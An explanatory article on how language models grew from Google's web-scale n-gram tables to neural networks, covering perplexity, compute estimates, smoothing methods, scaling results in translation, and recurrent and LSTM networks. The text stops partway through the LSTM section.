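# The growth of language models from web-scale n-grams to GPT-3, and the belief in scaling

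## What a language model is, and how its size and quality are measured

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next word from the words before it. Engineers first built language models as parts of speech recognisers and translation programs; today they are the core of chatbots and AI agents. Between 2007 and 2020, the largest models went from tables of word counts collected from the web to GPT-3, OpenAI's neural network with 175 billion adjustable numbers. Over the same years, some researchers came to believe that size was most of what mattered, and that the same kinds of model would keep getting better with more adjustable numbers, more text and more computing power. This belief is usually called the scaling hypothesis. Testing it requires a measure of size and a measure of quality, and there are several of each.

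### Predicting the next token

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A sensible model gives *blue*, *green* and *clear* fairly high probabilities here and *refrigerator* a very low one.

Predictions of single words are enough to score a whole sentence, because of the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence of words is the probability of the first word, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

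P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives *I* a probability of 0.05 as the first word, *really* 0.02 after "I", *like* 0.1 after "I really", and *chocolate* 0.01 after "I really like". The product is 0.000001, or one in a million. Any particular four-word sentence is improbable, so this figure means little until it is compared with another sentence's. The chain rule is exact, but models differ in how they estimate the factors on the right-hand side and in how much of the preceding text they use.

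Language models were originally used to compare sentences. "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish" sound much alike, and a speech recogniser needs a way to choose the first. For translation, *N-Gram Language Models* (O'Connor, 2024), a set of course slides, contrasts "i went to the movies" with the far less probable "i flew to the movies". In these systems, another component proposes candidates that fit the sound or the foreign sentence, and the language model helps to pick the most fluent one. A program can also generate text by drawing the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating.

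Language models often predict units smaller than a word. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which were whole words in older systems and are words or pieces of words in newer ones. Working with pieces lets a model spell out any word, letter by letter if necessary, including a surname that never occurred in its training text. A model with a fixed list of words would have no entry for that surname. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, sometimes use "token" and "word" interchangeably, which is harmless for most purposes.

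### Loss and perplexity

To test a language model, researchers run it over text that played no part in its training and record the probability it gave, at each position, to the token that really came next. The loss (in full, cross-entropy loss) is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the true tokens. A model that put probability 1 on every true token would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. Some recent publications plot "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss.

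Suppose a test text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average, the loss, is 1.386, and e^1.386 is 4. The same result can be found without logarithms. The product of the probabilities is 1/64, its reciprocal is 64, and the cube root of 64, used because there are three tokens, is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

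For example, Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The first model used only the overall frequency of each word and had a perplexity of 962. The second took account of one preceding word, which lowered the perplexity to 170, and the third took account of two, which lowered it to 109. The corresponding losses are 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69, so the same progress looks much more gradual on a chart of loss than on a chart of perplexity.

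No model can reduce the loss on ordinary prose to zero, because writers are not fully predictable. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having a person guess a text one letter at a time. When the person could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon calculated from the pattern of right and wrong guesses that the remaining uncertainty was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, where a bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. This is equivalent to choosing among 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely letters, out of an alphabet of 27 that included the space. Shannon's 1948 estimate was higher, at about 2.3 bits, but it only accounted for patterns of up to eight letters. The 1951 bounds are rough, because the samples were small and Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling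 error. Still, the drop between the two estimates shows how much of the predictability of English comes from long stretches of context.

Measuring loss in bits also shows how prediction relates to compression. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so the three tokens in the small example take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A model with a lower loss can therefore be used to store the same text in less space. For this reason, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats "predictor" and "compressor" as equivalent terms in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and proposes perplexity as a common measure for all model developers.

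### When two perplexities are comparable

To compare two models by perplexity, we have to test them on the same text, because some writing is easier to predict than other writing. Shannon found that guessing scores were generally somewhat poorer for newspaper articles, scientific work and poetry than for ordinary literary English. If one model has a perplexity of 30 on novels and another has 40 on news reports, we can't tell from those numbers which model is better. The test text must also be new to both models. If some of it was in a model's training data, that model's perplexity will be artificially low.

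Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how finely the tokenizer splits the text. The dataset that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) assembled at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* contained 16.2 billion words, which their tokenizer turned into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.41 tokens per word. If a model had a loss of 3 per token on such text, its perplexity per token would be e³, or about 20. Measured per word, the same model on the same text would have a loss of 4.24 and a perplexity of about 69. Jurafsky and Martin therefore restrict comparison to models with identical vocabularies. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters avoids this problem, but the models must still be tested on the same text.

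OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on the same held-out material from its codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Readers can therefore use these figures to rank the models against each other on that material, but cannot compare them with a rival company's loss on Wikipedia.

Even a fair comparison of losses only compares how well models predict text. Jurafsky and Martin advise confirming any gain in perplexity on an actual task, since better perplexity does not guarantee better performance there. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues judged that better language models often, but not always, improve the systems that contain them. Raschka makes a similar distinction for current models, but finds it striking how well log-perplexity still tracks their perceived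 performance in use.

Translation is usually scored with BLEU, which measures how many of the short word sequences in the machine's output also occur in human reference translations, with a penalty for output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A good translation can score badly if it uses different words from the references.

### Parameters, training tokens and training compute

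"Large" can refer to the model, to the text it learned from, or to the work of training it.

A parameter is a number in a neural network that is adjusted during training. The network represents tokens as lists of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters and adds up the products, layer after layer, to produce probabilities for the next token. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the loss on the training text. N is the number of parameters.

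A model's parameter count depends on whether it includes the embeddings, the table that holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues leave them out because they found that the trends were cleaner without them. For a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, they put the remainder at about 12 × (number of layers) × (width)², where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. An invented model with 10 layers and a width of 1,000 would have 12 × 10 × 1,000², or 120 million, parameters. With the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used, the embedding table would add another 50 million, so someone could fairly give the model's size as either 120 million or 170 million parameters. The choice hardly matters in very large models, where the table is a much smaller share of the total.

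The amount of training text, D, is measured in tokens. When D is used to calculate the compute needed for training, it must include every token processed, so text that the model processes twice counts twice.

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on decimal numbers. For larger totals researchers use the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations every second for a whole day, which comes to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. For a dense transformer, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple rule connects the three measures:

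C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to process one training token. In the forward pass, from input to prediction, the network multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. The training program then works backwards from the error in the prediction to calculate how a change in each parameter would have affected that error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so it adds about 4. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

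If the invented model trains on 2.5 billion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (1.2 × 10⁸) × (2.5 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A machine running at a steady 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish in 1,800 seconds, or half an hour, which is 1/48 of a petaflop/s-day. Doubling the parameters alone doubles the bill, and doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples it. (For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the same rule gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations.)

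The rule omits the work transformers do to compare the tokens in a passage with one another, which increases with the length of the passage. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the invented model would need about 9 percent more operations than the rule predicts if it handled passages of 1,024 tokens. That share shrinks as models get wider, and it is a small error for estimates that range over many powers of ten. The rule's restriction to dense networks is more serious. A network that uses only some of its parameters on each token takes less computation to train than its full parameter count would suggest, and a table of word counts does not learn by this procedure at all, so comparing size across kinds of model requires care.

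### Power laws

Much of the case for scaling rests on plots of loss against size, and on the claim that the points follow a power law. A power law is a relation of the form

y = a × x^(−k)

where a and k are constants. Whenever x doubles, y changes by the same factor, 2^(−k), no matter where one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log a − k × log x

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −k, with log x and log y in place of x and y. A power law therefore appears as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten.

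Shannon's 1951 paper plots the frequency of English words against their rank. The most common word, *the*, makes up 7.1% of running text, and the second, *of*, makes up 3.4%, about half as much. On logarithmic axes, the points for thousands of words lie close to a line with slope −1, which means that doubling the rank roughly halves the frequency.

The exponent is much smaller for language models. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.076, when neither data nor training time was the limit. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

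A straight line on logarithmic axes is also easy to extend too far, as Shannon noticed with word frequencies. If the formula held for every rank, the frequencies would add up to more than one, which is impossible; they already reach one at the 8,727th word. Similarly, under a pure power law, loss approaches zero as parameters are added, but human writing has some uncertainty that no predictor can remove. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that their trends would eventually flatten, although they saw no sign of it in the range they tested. The formula does not show where the flattening begins, so that has to be measured.

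## N-gram models trained on web text, and the early case for more data

Translation researchers at Google were plotting translation quality against the amount of training text fifteen years before Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws to transformers. Their language models were tables that recorded how often short sequences of words occurred in news archives and on web pages, and used no neural networks. Translation quality rose by a similar amount each time the text doubled, and results like this encouraged a belief that more data helps more than better algorithms.

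### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next word from at most the n−1 words before it and ignores everything earlier, so a 5-gram model looks back at four words. For a 3-gram model, the simplest estimate is

P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) ≈ count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

This is the fraction of the occurrences of "w₁ w₂" that have w₃ as the next word.

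*Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a 2008 patent application by Brants, Popat and three colleagues at Google, illustrates the counting with a corpus of three lines: "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose". If the end of a line counts as a token, the corpus has 13 tokens. The words *a* and *rose* occur four times each, *is* occurs twice, and the end of a line occurs three times. *Rose* comes before *is* once and ends a line three times. After *rose*, a 2-gram model therefore gives *is* a probability of 1/4, the end of the line 3/4, and every other continuation zero.

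By the chain rule, one of those zeros makes the probability of a whole sentence zero and the model's loss on it infinite. Collecting more text helps only slowly, because the number of possible sequences grows so fast with n. In 2006 Google released counts from 1.02 trillion words of public web pages to other research groups on six DVDs (Franz and Brants, 2006, *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*). The 13.6 million distinct words in the vocabulary can form about 4.6 × 10³⁵ different five-word sequences, but a trillion-word text can contain only about a trillion of them.

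Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that nobody will ever write, but the sensible ones together occur often. *Language Models*, a set of course slides by Neves (2016), tabulates word pairs from the proceedings of the European Parliament. About 1.1 million pairs occurred exactly once in the training text, and 7.5 billion possible pairs never occurred. In a separate test text, the unseen pairs appeared an average of 0.00016 times each, or about 1.2 million times in total. A model that relied on raw counts would have assigned each of those occurrences a probability of zero.

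The same table shows that raw counts are too generous to rare pairs.

| Occurrences in training text | Average occurrences in test text | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3.35 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 0.65 |

A word pair that occurred once in training often did so by chance, and on average it occurred less than half as often in the test text. The training count was too high by nearly the same amount, a little over half an occurrence, whether the pair occurred twice or five times.

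### Smoothing

A smoothing method takes some probability from the sequences that occurred in training and gives it to those that did not. Backoff is one way to decide how much each unseen sequence should get, using the count of a shorter sequence. Neves gives the example of "Scottish beer drinkers" and "Scottish beer eaters". If neither phrase occurs in the corpus, three-word counts cannot show which is more likely, but the counts of "beer drinkers" and "beer eaters" probably can.

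Kneser-Ney smoothing, which Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney published in 1995, became the standard refined method. It starts by subtracting a fixed amount from each count, a step the table above supports. If the amount is 0.5 in the rose corpus, then after *rose* the count for *is* falls from 1 to 0.5 and the count for the end of the line falls from 3 to 2.5. Dividing by the four occurrences of *rose* gives probabilities of 0.125 and 0.625, which leaves 0.25 to redistribute.

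Kneser-Ney smoothing divides this remainder according to how many different words each word has followed, rather than how frequent it is. In the rose corpus, *a* and *rose* are equally frequent, but *rose* only follows *a*, while *a* occurs both after *is* and at the start of a line. The method therefore gives *a* twice as large a share of the 0.25 as *rose*. In ordinary English, "Francisco" is common but almost always follows "San", so its frequency is a poor guide to how likely it is after other words. Counting the different words it has followed corrects for this.

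Most later systems used a modified version, which Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues describe in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation*. In this version, the amount subtracted depends on whether the count is one, two, or three or more. The model always blends in estimates from shorter sequences, even when the full sequence occurred. Its low perplexity made it popular, and 5-gram models of this kind later served as a baseline for neural networks.

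The method takes a lot of computing resources on large corpora. A program has to count how many different words precede each sequence, then add up the counts of every word that follows each context so that the probabilities sum to one. It also needs the full counts, including sequences that occur only once. With enough text, though, the choice of method may matter less. Chen and Goodman (1999) compared the most widely used smoothing techniques and found that training data size affected their relative performance more than any other factor they examined.

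### Stupid Backoff

In a conference paper with the same title as the patent application, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) proposed a much cruder scheme that they called Stupid Backoff. For three-word sequences the rule is

S(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂), if the sequence "w₁ w₂ w₃" occurs in the corpus

S(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = 0.4 × S(w₃ | w₂), if it does not

If the two-word sequence is also missing, the program multiplies by 0.4 again and uses the single word's frequency, count(w₃)/N, where N is the number of tokens in the corpus.

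In the rose corpus, "is a" occurs twice, and *rose* follows both times, so its score after "is a" is 1. The sequence "rose a rose" never occurs, so the program drops the first word to score the last one. *Rose* follows *a* four times out of four, which gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. To score *is* after "is a", the program backs off twice, because neither "is a is" nor "a is" occurs. The result is 0.4 × 0.4 × 2/13, or about 0.025.

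These scores are not probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. After "is a", *rose* has a score of 1, and the other possible continuations score about 0.049 for *a*, 0.037 for the end of the line and 0.025 for *is*, for a total of 1.11. Kneser-Ney smoothing avoids this by moving some probability from seen sequences to unseen ones, whereas Stupid Backoff keeps seen sequences at their full relative frequency and adds scores for the rest.

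A translation program can use Stupid Backoff's scores even though they do not sum to one, because it only has to rank candidate sentences. But a true perplexity requires probabilities that sum to one, so Stupid Backoff has to be compared with Kneser-Ney smoothing on some practical result, such as BLEU.

Brants and colleagues chose the factor of 0.4 because it worked, without deriving it from theory. They also describe ways to choose a separate factor for each sequence length. One is based on how often sequences from held-out text occur in the model. In their example, it gives a factor of 0.70 for backing off from five words to four and 0.11 for backing off from two words to one.

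### Two trillion tokens

The language model was one of two main parts in a translation system of that period. To translate a French sentence f, the system searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor comes from the language model, which needs only English text. The second comes from a translation model, which learns from parallel text, meaning documents together with their human translations. Parallel text was scarce. *Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2005), a tutorial by the researcher who built Google's translation team, lists more than 150 million words of Arabic-English parallel text from the main research supplier. Och put the amount of text on the web at far more than 200 billion words. The language model could therefore grow the most.

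To count sequences in so much text, Google used MapReduce, its framework for splitting a job across many machines. In the map step, each machine reads its own portion of the text and writes out every sequence it finds with a count of one. The framework then sends all entries for the same sequence to one machine, which adds up their counts in the reduce step. If three machines each read one line of the rose corpus, they find *a* once, once and twice, and a fourth machine adds these counts to get four.

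Where the counts are stored also matters, because fetching them from other machines wastes time. Brants and colleagues assign sequences to machines by their first two words when they calculate relative frequencies. One machine then holds the counts for both "is a rose" and "is a" and can divide one by the other. Assigning sequences by the first word alone would overload some machines, since a few very common words begin a large share of all sequences. For the backoff scores, they group sequences by their last two words and copy the single-word counts to every machine, so a machine can shorten a sequence repeatedly using only its own data.

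With this system, Brants and colleagues trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens, and the largest contained up to 300 billion n-grams. GPT-3 has fewer parameters, though a stored count is not the same as a trained parameter. Only the crude method, Stupid Backoff, was used at that scale. Heafield and colleagues report that the Google team's Kneser-Ney model, trained on 31 billion words, took 400 machines two days, while Stupid Backoff reached 1.8 trillion tokens, about 58 times as much text.

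Brants and colleagues also found that Stupid Backoff, though cruder, approached the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the training data grew, probably because smoothing matters most where counts are missing or small. In a larger corpus, more of the sequences in a candidate translation occur in full, so the program backs off less often, and the counts it uses are larger and more reliable. Stupid Backoff on 1.8 trillion words had become an attractive alternative to Kneser-Ney smoothing on 31 billion.

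Few teams could afford the hardware for the largest n-gram models. Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) reports Och's view that the best translation systems can hold hundreds of gigabytes of data in memory. Schwenk (2008) described a recent trend of spreading the model over a cluster of machines and querying them over a network, and noted that such clusters were not always practical or affordable. Och found that he could save memory by storing each language model probability in only 4 bits, instead of the usual 32 or 64, with almost no change in translation quality.

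### Half a BLEU point per doubling

In 2005 Google entered the yearly translation evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Och (2005) announced the entry in an August blog post and contrasted Google's statistical approach with the handwritten rules behind many commercial products. The tutorial followed in September and contains the clearest early statement of how much additional text helped.

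Och kept the rest of the Arabic-English translation system the same and increased the news text used to train its language model from 75 million words to 18 billion in eight steps. Each doubling added about 0.5 BLEU points. Adding a model trained on 219 billion words of general web text then brought the score to roughly 53. Doubling the parallel text, which trains the translation model rather than the language model, added about 2.5 points.

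Och forecast from the trend that doubling both kinds of text would add 3 points, so doubling both twice would raise the score from 53 to 59. He estimated that human translators would score about 63 on the same test. He treated the trend as something he could extend and use for planning, much as developers of neural networks later treated their loss curves.

The measurements were less precise than a smooth line suggests. By Och's rule of thumb, a difference in BLEU has to be about 1 point to be statistically significant on a test of 20,000 words. A single doubling of the news text raised the score by less than that, so the evidence is the steady rise over eight doublings. Och also warned that BLEU could not rank translations of human quality, since machine output sometimes beat the estimated human score while people still judged it worse. The score was therefore least meaningful at the upper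 end of the forecast.

### Web-scale models outside Google

In 2006, Franz and Brants released Google's counts from a trillion words of text to other groups. To keep the files small, Google had dropped every sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times and every word that occurred fewer than 200 times. This left 1.18 billion five-word sequences. A year earlier, Och had reported 45.6 billion five-word sequences from about a fifth as much text, and two thirds of them occurred only once. He found that filtering out rare sequences hurt translation slightly. The loss is worse with Kneser-Ney smoothing, which uses the rare counts to calculate how much to subtract from each count.

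Heafield and colleagues, at Edinburgh and elsewhere, soon made refined smoothing practical at a similar scale with a program that sorts the counts on disk instead of holding them all in memory. In 2.8 days, one machine with 140 gigabytes of memory built a full Kneser-Ney model from 126 billion tokens of web text. They added the model to systems that had placed first in a 2013 translation contest among entries restricted to the organisers' data. The language models in those systems had used 7 billion tokens of English. The score rose by 0.8 BLEU points for each of the three source languages, Czech, French and Spanish.

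In 2014, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen published *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, which used text from a public archive of web pages. They removed duplicate lines, which made up about 80 percent of the English text, and were left with 975 billion tokens of English. One line, "Add to", had occurred 1.4 billion times. Their Kneser-Ney model of this text contains 500 billion distinct n-grams and takes up 5.6 terabytes.

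Buck and colleagues report that their web models improved translation by 0.5 to 1.4 BLEU points. The giant English model could account for only one of these gains, 0.9 points for translation from Hindi into English, because a translation system needs a language model of the language it translates into. The other gains came from much smaller collections. Translation into Russian improved by 1.2 points with 21 billion tokens, into Czech by 0.6 with 6 billion, and into German by 0.5 with 52 billion. The largest gain, 1.4 points, was for translation into Hindi, where the system without web text was weakest. The gains did not correspond to the amount of text added, so the starting point evidently mattered too.

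### The belief that data beats algorithms

The best-known early support for the belief in scaling came from a 2001 experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft Research. They studied how well programs could choose between words that writers often confuse, such as *principle* and *principal*. The task needs no human labelling, since well-edited text already contains the right answers. Earlier studies had trained on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, trained four learning methods on larger and larger portions, and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text and was still rising at a billion words. Adding text generally made more difference than changing the method. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided time and money between developing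 algorithms and collecting text.

Google's translation results supported the same conclusion. Summarizing the 2005 evaluation, Och described the best systems as simple, with no grammatical parser or dictionary of word meanings, and listed this among the surprises of the field. The best statistical system scored 51 on Arabic-English news, compared with 10 to 34 for some commercial systems. Franz and Brants wrote that "there's no data like more data" to explain why they had enlarged their corpus tenfold three times.

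In 2009 three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, turned the belief into general advice in their essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had made the most progress because people produce transcripts and translations in large numbers for their own purposes, and a program can learn from these without anyone labelling examples. They advised researchers to look for tasks where such data already exist and to use models that can take advantage of them.

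The experiments of Banko and Brill and of Och directly support the claim that a simple model keeps improving as its data grow, over the ranges they tested. The convergence of Stupid Backoff with Kneser-Ney smoothing supports the claim that differences between methods shrink as data grow, but only for two ways of filling gaps in the same kind of table. None of these experiments tested the much stronger claim that a research group should always prefer more data to a better kind of model, because none included a model that could use context in a fundamentally different way.

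In 2007, *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models* combined n-grams from up to a trillion words of web documents with language models that used grammatical structure. The combination raised translation scores by up to 1.6 BLEU points.

### The price of a doubling, and the wrong kind of text

If each doubling adds the same number of points, each equal gain requires twice as much new text as the last. At 0.5 points per doubling, Och's system would have needed 20 doublings of its news text to gain the 10 points that separated it from the estimated human score. That is about a million times as much text, or 19 quadrillion words instead of 18 billion, and no news archive is anywhere near that large. At 2.5 points per doubling, parallel text would have needed only four doublings, or 16 times as much, but human translators had to produce that text.

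Later experiments suggest that each doubling of general web text improved translation less than a doubling of Och's news text. Buck and colleagues trained language models on growing samples of Spanish web text, from 50 million lines to 1.3 billion, and tested them in translating English news articles from two years into Spanish. The last column below gives the rate per doubling, calculated from their scores and those of Heafield and colleagues.

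| Experiment | Growth in text | Gain in BLEU | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Och, news text, Arabic to English | 75 million to 18 billion words | about 4 | about 0.5 |
| Heafield and colleagues, web text, three languages to English | 7 billion to 133 billion tokens | 0.8 | about 0.2 |
| Buck and colleagues, web text, English to Spanish, 2012 test | 50 million to 1.3 billion lines | 1.4 | about 0.3 |
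| Buck and colleagues, web text, English to Spanish, 2013 test | 50 million to 1.3 billion lines | 0.5 | about 0.1 |

The rows come from different systems and languages, so the comparison is rough. Even the results on the two Spanish tests differ by a factor of nearly three. Buck and colleagues warn that the web crawl may have included some test sentences. That risk is greater for the older test, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

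The kind of text explains part of the difference. Translation contests mostly used news, which is written very differently from web pages such as product listings. In English, the 975-billion-token web model still had a perplexity of 59 on a news test, against 94 for a blend of all the smaller and cleaner collections the contest allowed. In French, the 49-billion-token web model did worse than the cleaner blend, with a perplexity of 66 against 62. Enough web text could thus make up for its poor fit with news, but the French collection was too small.

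Adding unsuitable text can even do harm. Lewis (2010) describes how a large body of text from outside a subject area can overwhelm the smaller body from within it, so that a translation system loses the specialised meanings and phrasing it needs. However, a system trained only on the specialised text misses general patterns of the language. Lewis describes training separate language models on the two bodies of text, which keeps the benefit of the larger one without letting it overwhelm the smaller one.

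In 2016 Google replaced its n-gram-based translation system with a neural network that reads the entire source sentence before translating it. Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* reports 55 to 85 percent fewer errors on several major language pairs, as judged by bilingual raters on sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. The choice of model still mattered after ten years of experience with enormous count tables.

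### A longer window

A 5-gram model predicts each word from at most the previous four, however much text it is trained on. If a paragraph about Cambridge ends with "she was educated at Trinity", the model cannot use the name of the city to predict "Trinity". Longer sequences would provide more context, but a table of them soon becomes too large to manage. According to *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), even a table of five-word sequences for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes.

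Liu and colleagues' program stores the corpus itself instead of the table, along with a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, just as words beginning with "inter" are together in a dictionary. To count a phrase of any length, the program finds the first and last occurrences in the list and subtracts. The index takes 7 bytes per token, and the combined indexes cover 5 trillion tokens, making this the largest n-gram model built up to then.

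To predict the next token, the program finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the corpus and checks what followed it there. Stupid Backoff shortens the context whenever a particular next token never followed it, but this program does so only when the context itself never occurs, so its results are true probabilities. The token that comes next can still have a probability of zero, which would make the perplexity infinite, so Liu and colleagues measured accuracy instead, counting a prediction as correct if the true token had a probability above one half.

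The test used a corpus of 360 billion tokens, excluding documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The unlimited model predicted 47 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model trained on the same corpus. At half of all positions, at least the six preceding tokens occurred verbatim somewhere in the corpus, so the 5-gram model, which uses only four, regularly discarded usable context. Where the match was 15 tokens or longer, the unlimited model's accuracy was above 75 percent.

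The short window had therefore been a handicap, and at this scale more text did not remove it. The count tables also held information that neural networks lacked. When Liu and colleagues averaged their model's predictions with those of neural networks, perplexity fell by up to 73 percent compared with the networks alone.

Even without the limit, the model failed to predict more than half of the tokens. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names that had already begun, but poor at supplying the first token of a name, which required recalling a fact. It also depended on exact matches, so it treated "beer drinkers" and "ale drinkers" as unrelated, and a thousand examples of one gave it no information about the other.

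## Recurrent networks and the first billion-parameter language models

Neural language models represent each word as a list of numbers that are adjusted during training. Words with similar uses can end up with similar numbers, so evidence about one word can improve predictions for others like it. Recurrent networks also removed the restriction to a fixed window of a few preceding words. By 2016, a recurrent network with about a billion parameters had less than half the perplexity of a 5-gram model trained on the same text.

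### Word vectors

*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) introduced a network that represents each word as a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers. In the paper's example, seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" in the training text should make "A dog was running in a room" more likely. The two sentences share only the word *in*, so 5-gram counts from one provide almost no information about the other.

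To predict the next word, the network looks up the vectors of the previous few words and joins them into one long list, x. It then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

Here W, U and H are grids of parameters, b and d are lists of parameters, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A final step, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

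P(word i) = e^(yᵢ) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂) + … )

Training adjusts the word vectors together with the other parameters. Because similar words tend to follow *cat* and *dog*, training moves the vectors for *cat* and *dog* closer together. The output changes smoothly with x, so replacing one vector with a nearby one changes the predictions only slightly. Each sentence about cats therefore also improves predictions about dogs, without anyone labeling the two words as similar.

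Each word added to the window multiplies the number of possible word sequences, but the size of the network grows only in proportion to the vocabulary and the window. Bengio and colleagues' network for Associated Press news had a vocabulary of 17,964 words and a window of five previous words, which by their formula gives about 12 million parameters.

Trained on 800,000 words from a small collection of English texts, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312, while the network had 276 on its own and 252 when averaged with a 3-gram model. A longer window helped the network but hardly changed the n-gram results. On 14 million words of news, the averaged model's advantage was smaller, at 109 against 117 for the best n-gram model, but the network had made only five passes through the text and showed no sign of having learned all it could.

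Those five passes took three weeks on 40 processors. A model based on a count table can look up one probability directly, but the network had to score all 17,964 words in its vocabulary to calculate one. The output layer, which computed these scores, accounted for 99.7 percent of the arithmetic, and a larger vocabulary would require even more.

### One step of an LSTM

A recurrent network has no fixed window. It reads one token at a time and updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. In the simplest version, the update is

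hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the vector of the current token and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous one. A softmax layer then uses hₜ to predict the next token. In principle, the state can carry information from any earlier point in the text.

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train to use information from many steps earlier. The training program traces a prediction error backwards through the earlier steps, multiplying the error signal by some factor at each one. If the factor is 0.8, only about 1 percent of the signal remains after 20 steps, so the parameters barely adjust to what happened that long ago. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

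Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in the 1990s to solve it. An LSTM has a second list of numbers, the cell state c, which can pass from step to step with little change. Three gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1, control what happens to it. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, give the equations for the common version, shown here without some optional connections:

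fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + R_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)  (forget gate)

iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + R_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)  (input gate)

oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + R_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)  (output gate)

zₜ = tanh(W_z xₜ + R_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)  (candidate content)

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × zₜ  (new cell state)

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)  (new hidden state)

The function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of each old cell value to keep, the input gate sets how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate sets how much of the result to pass on to the prediction and the next step.

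Suppose one cell holds 2.0, and at the next token f = 0.9, i = 0.5, z = −0.6 and o = 0.8. The new cell value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 1.5. Its tanh is about 0.91, so the cell's output is 0.8 × 0.91, or about 0.72. If the forget gate were 1 and the input gate 0, the cell would still hold 2.0. A cell could use this to record that a quotation is still open until the closing mark arrives.

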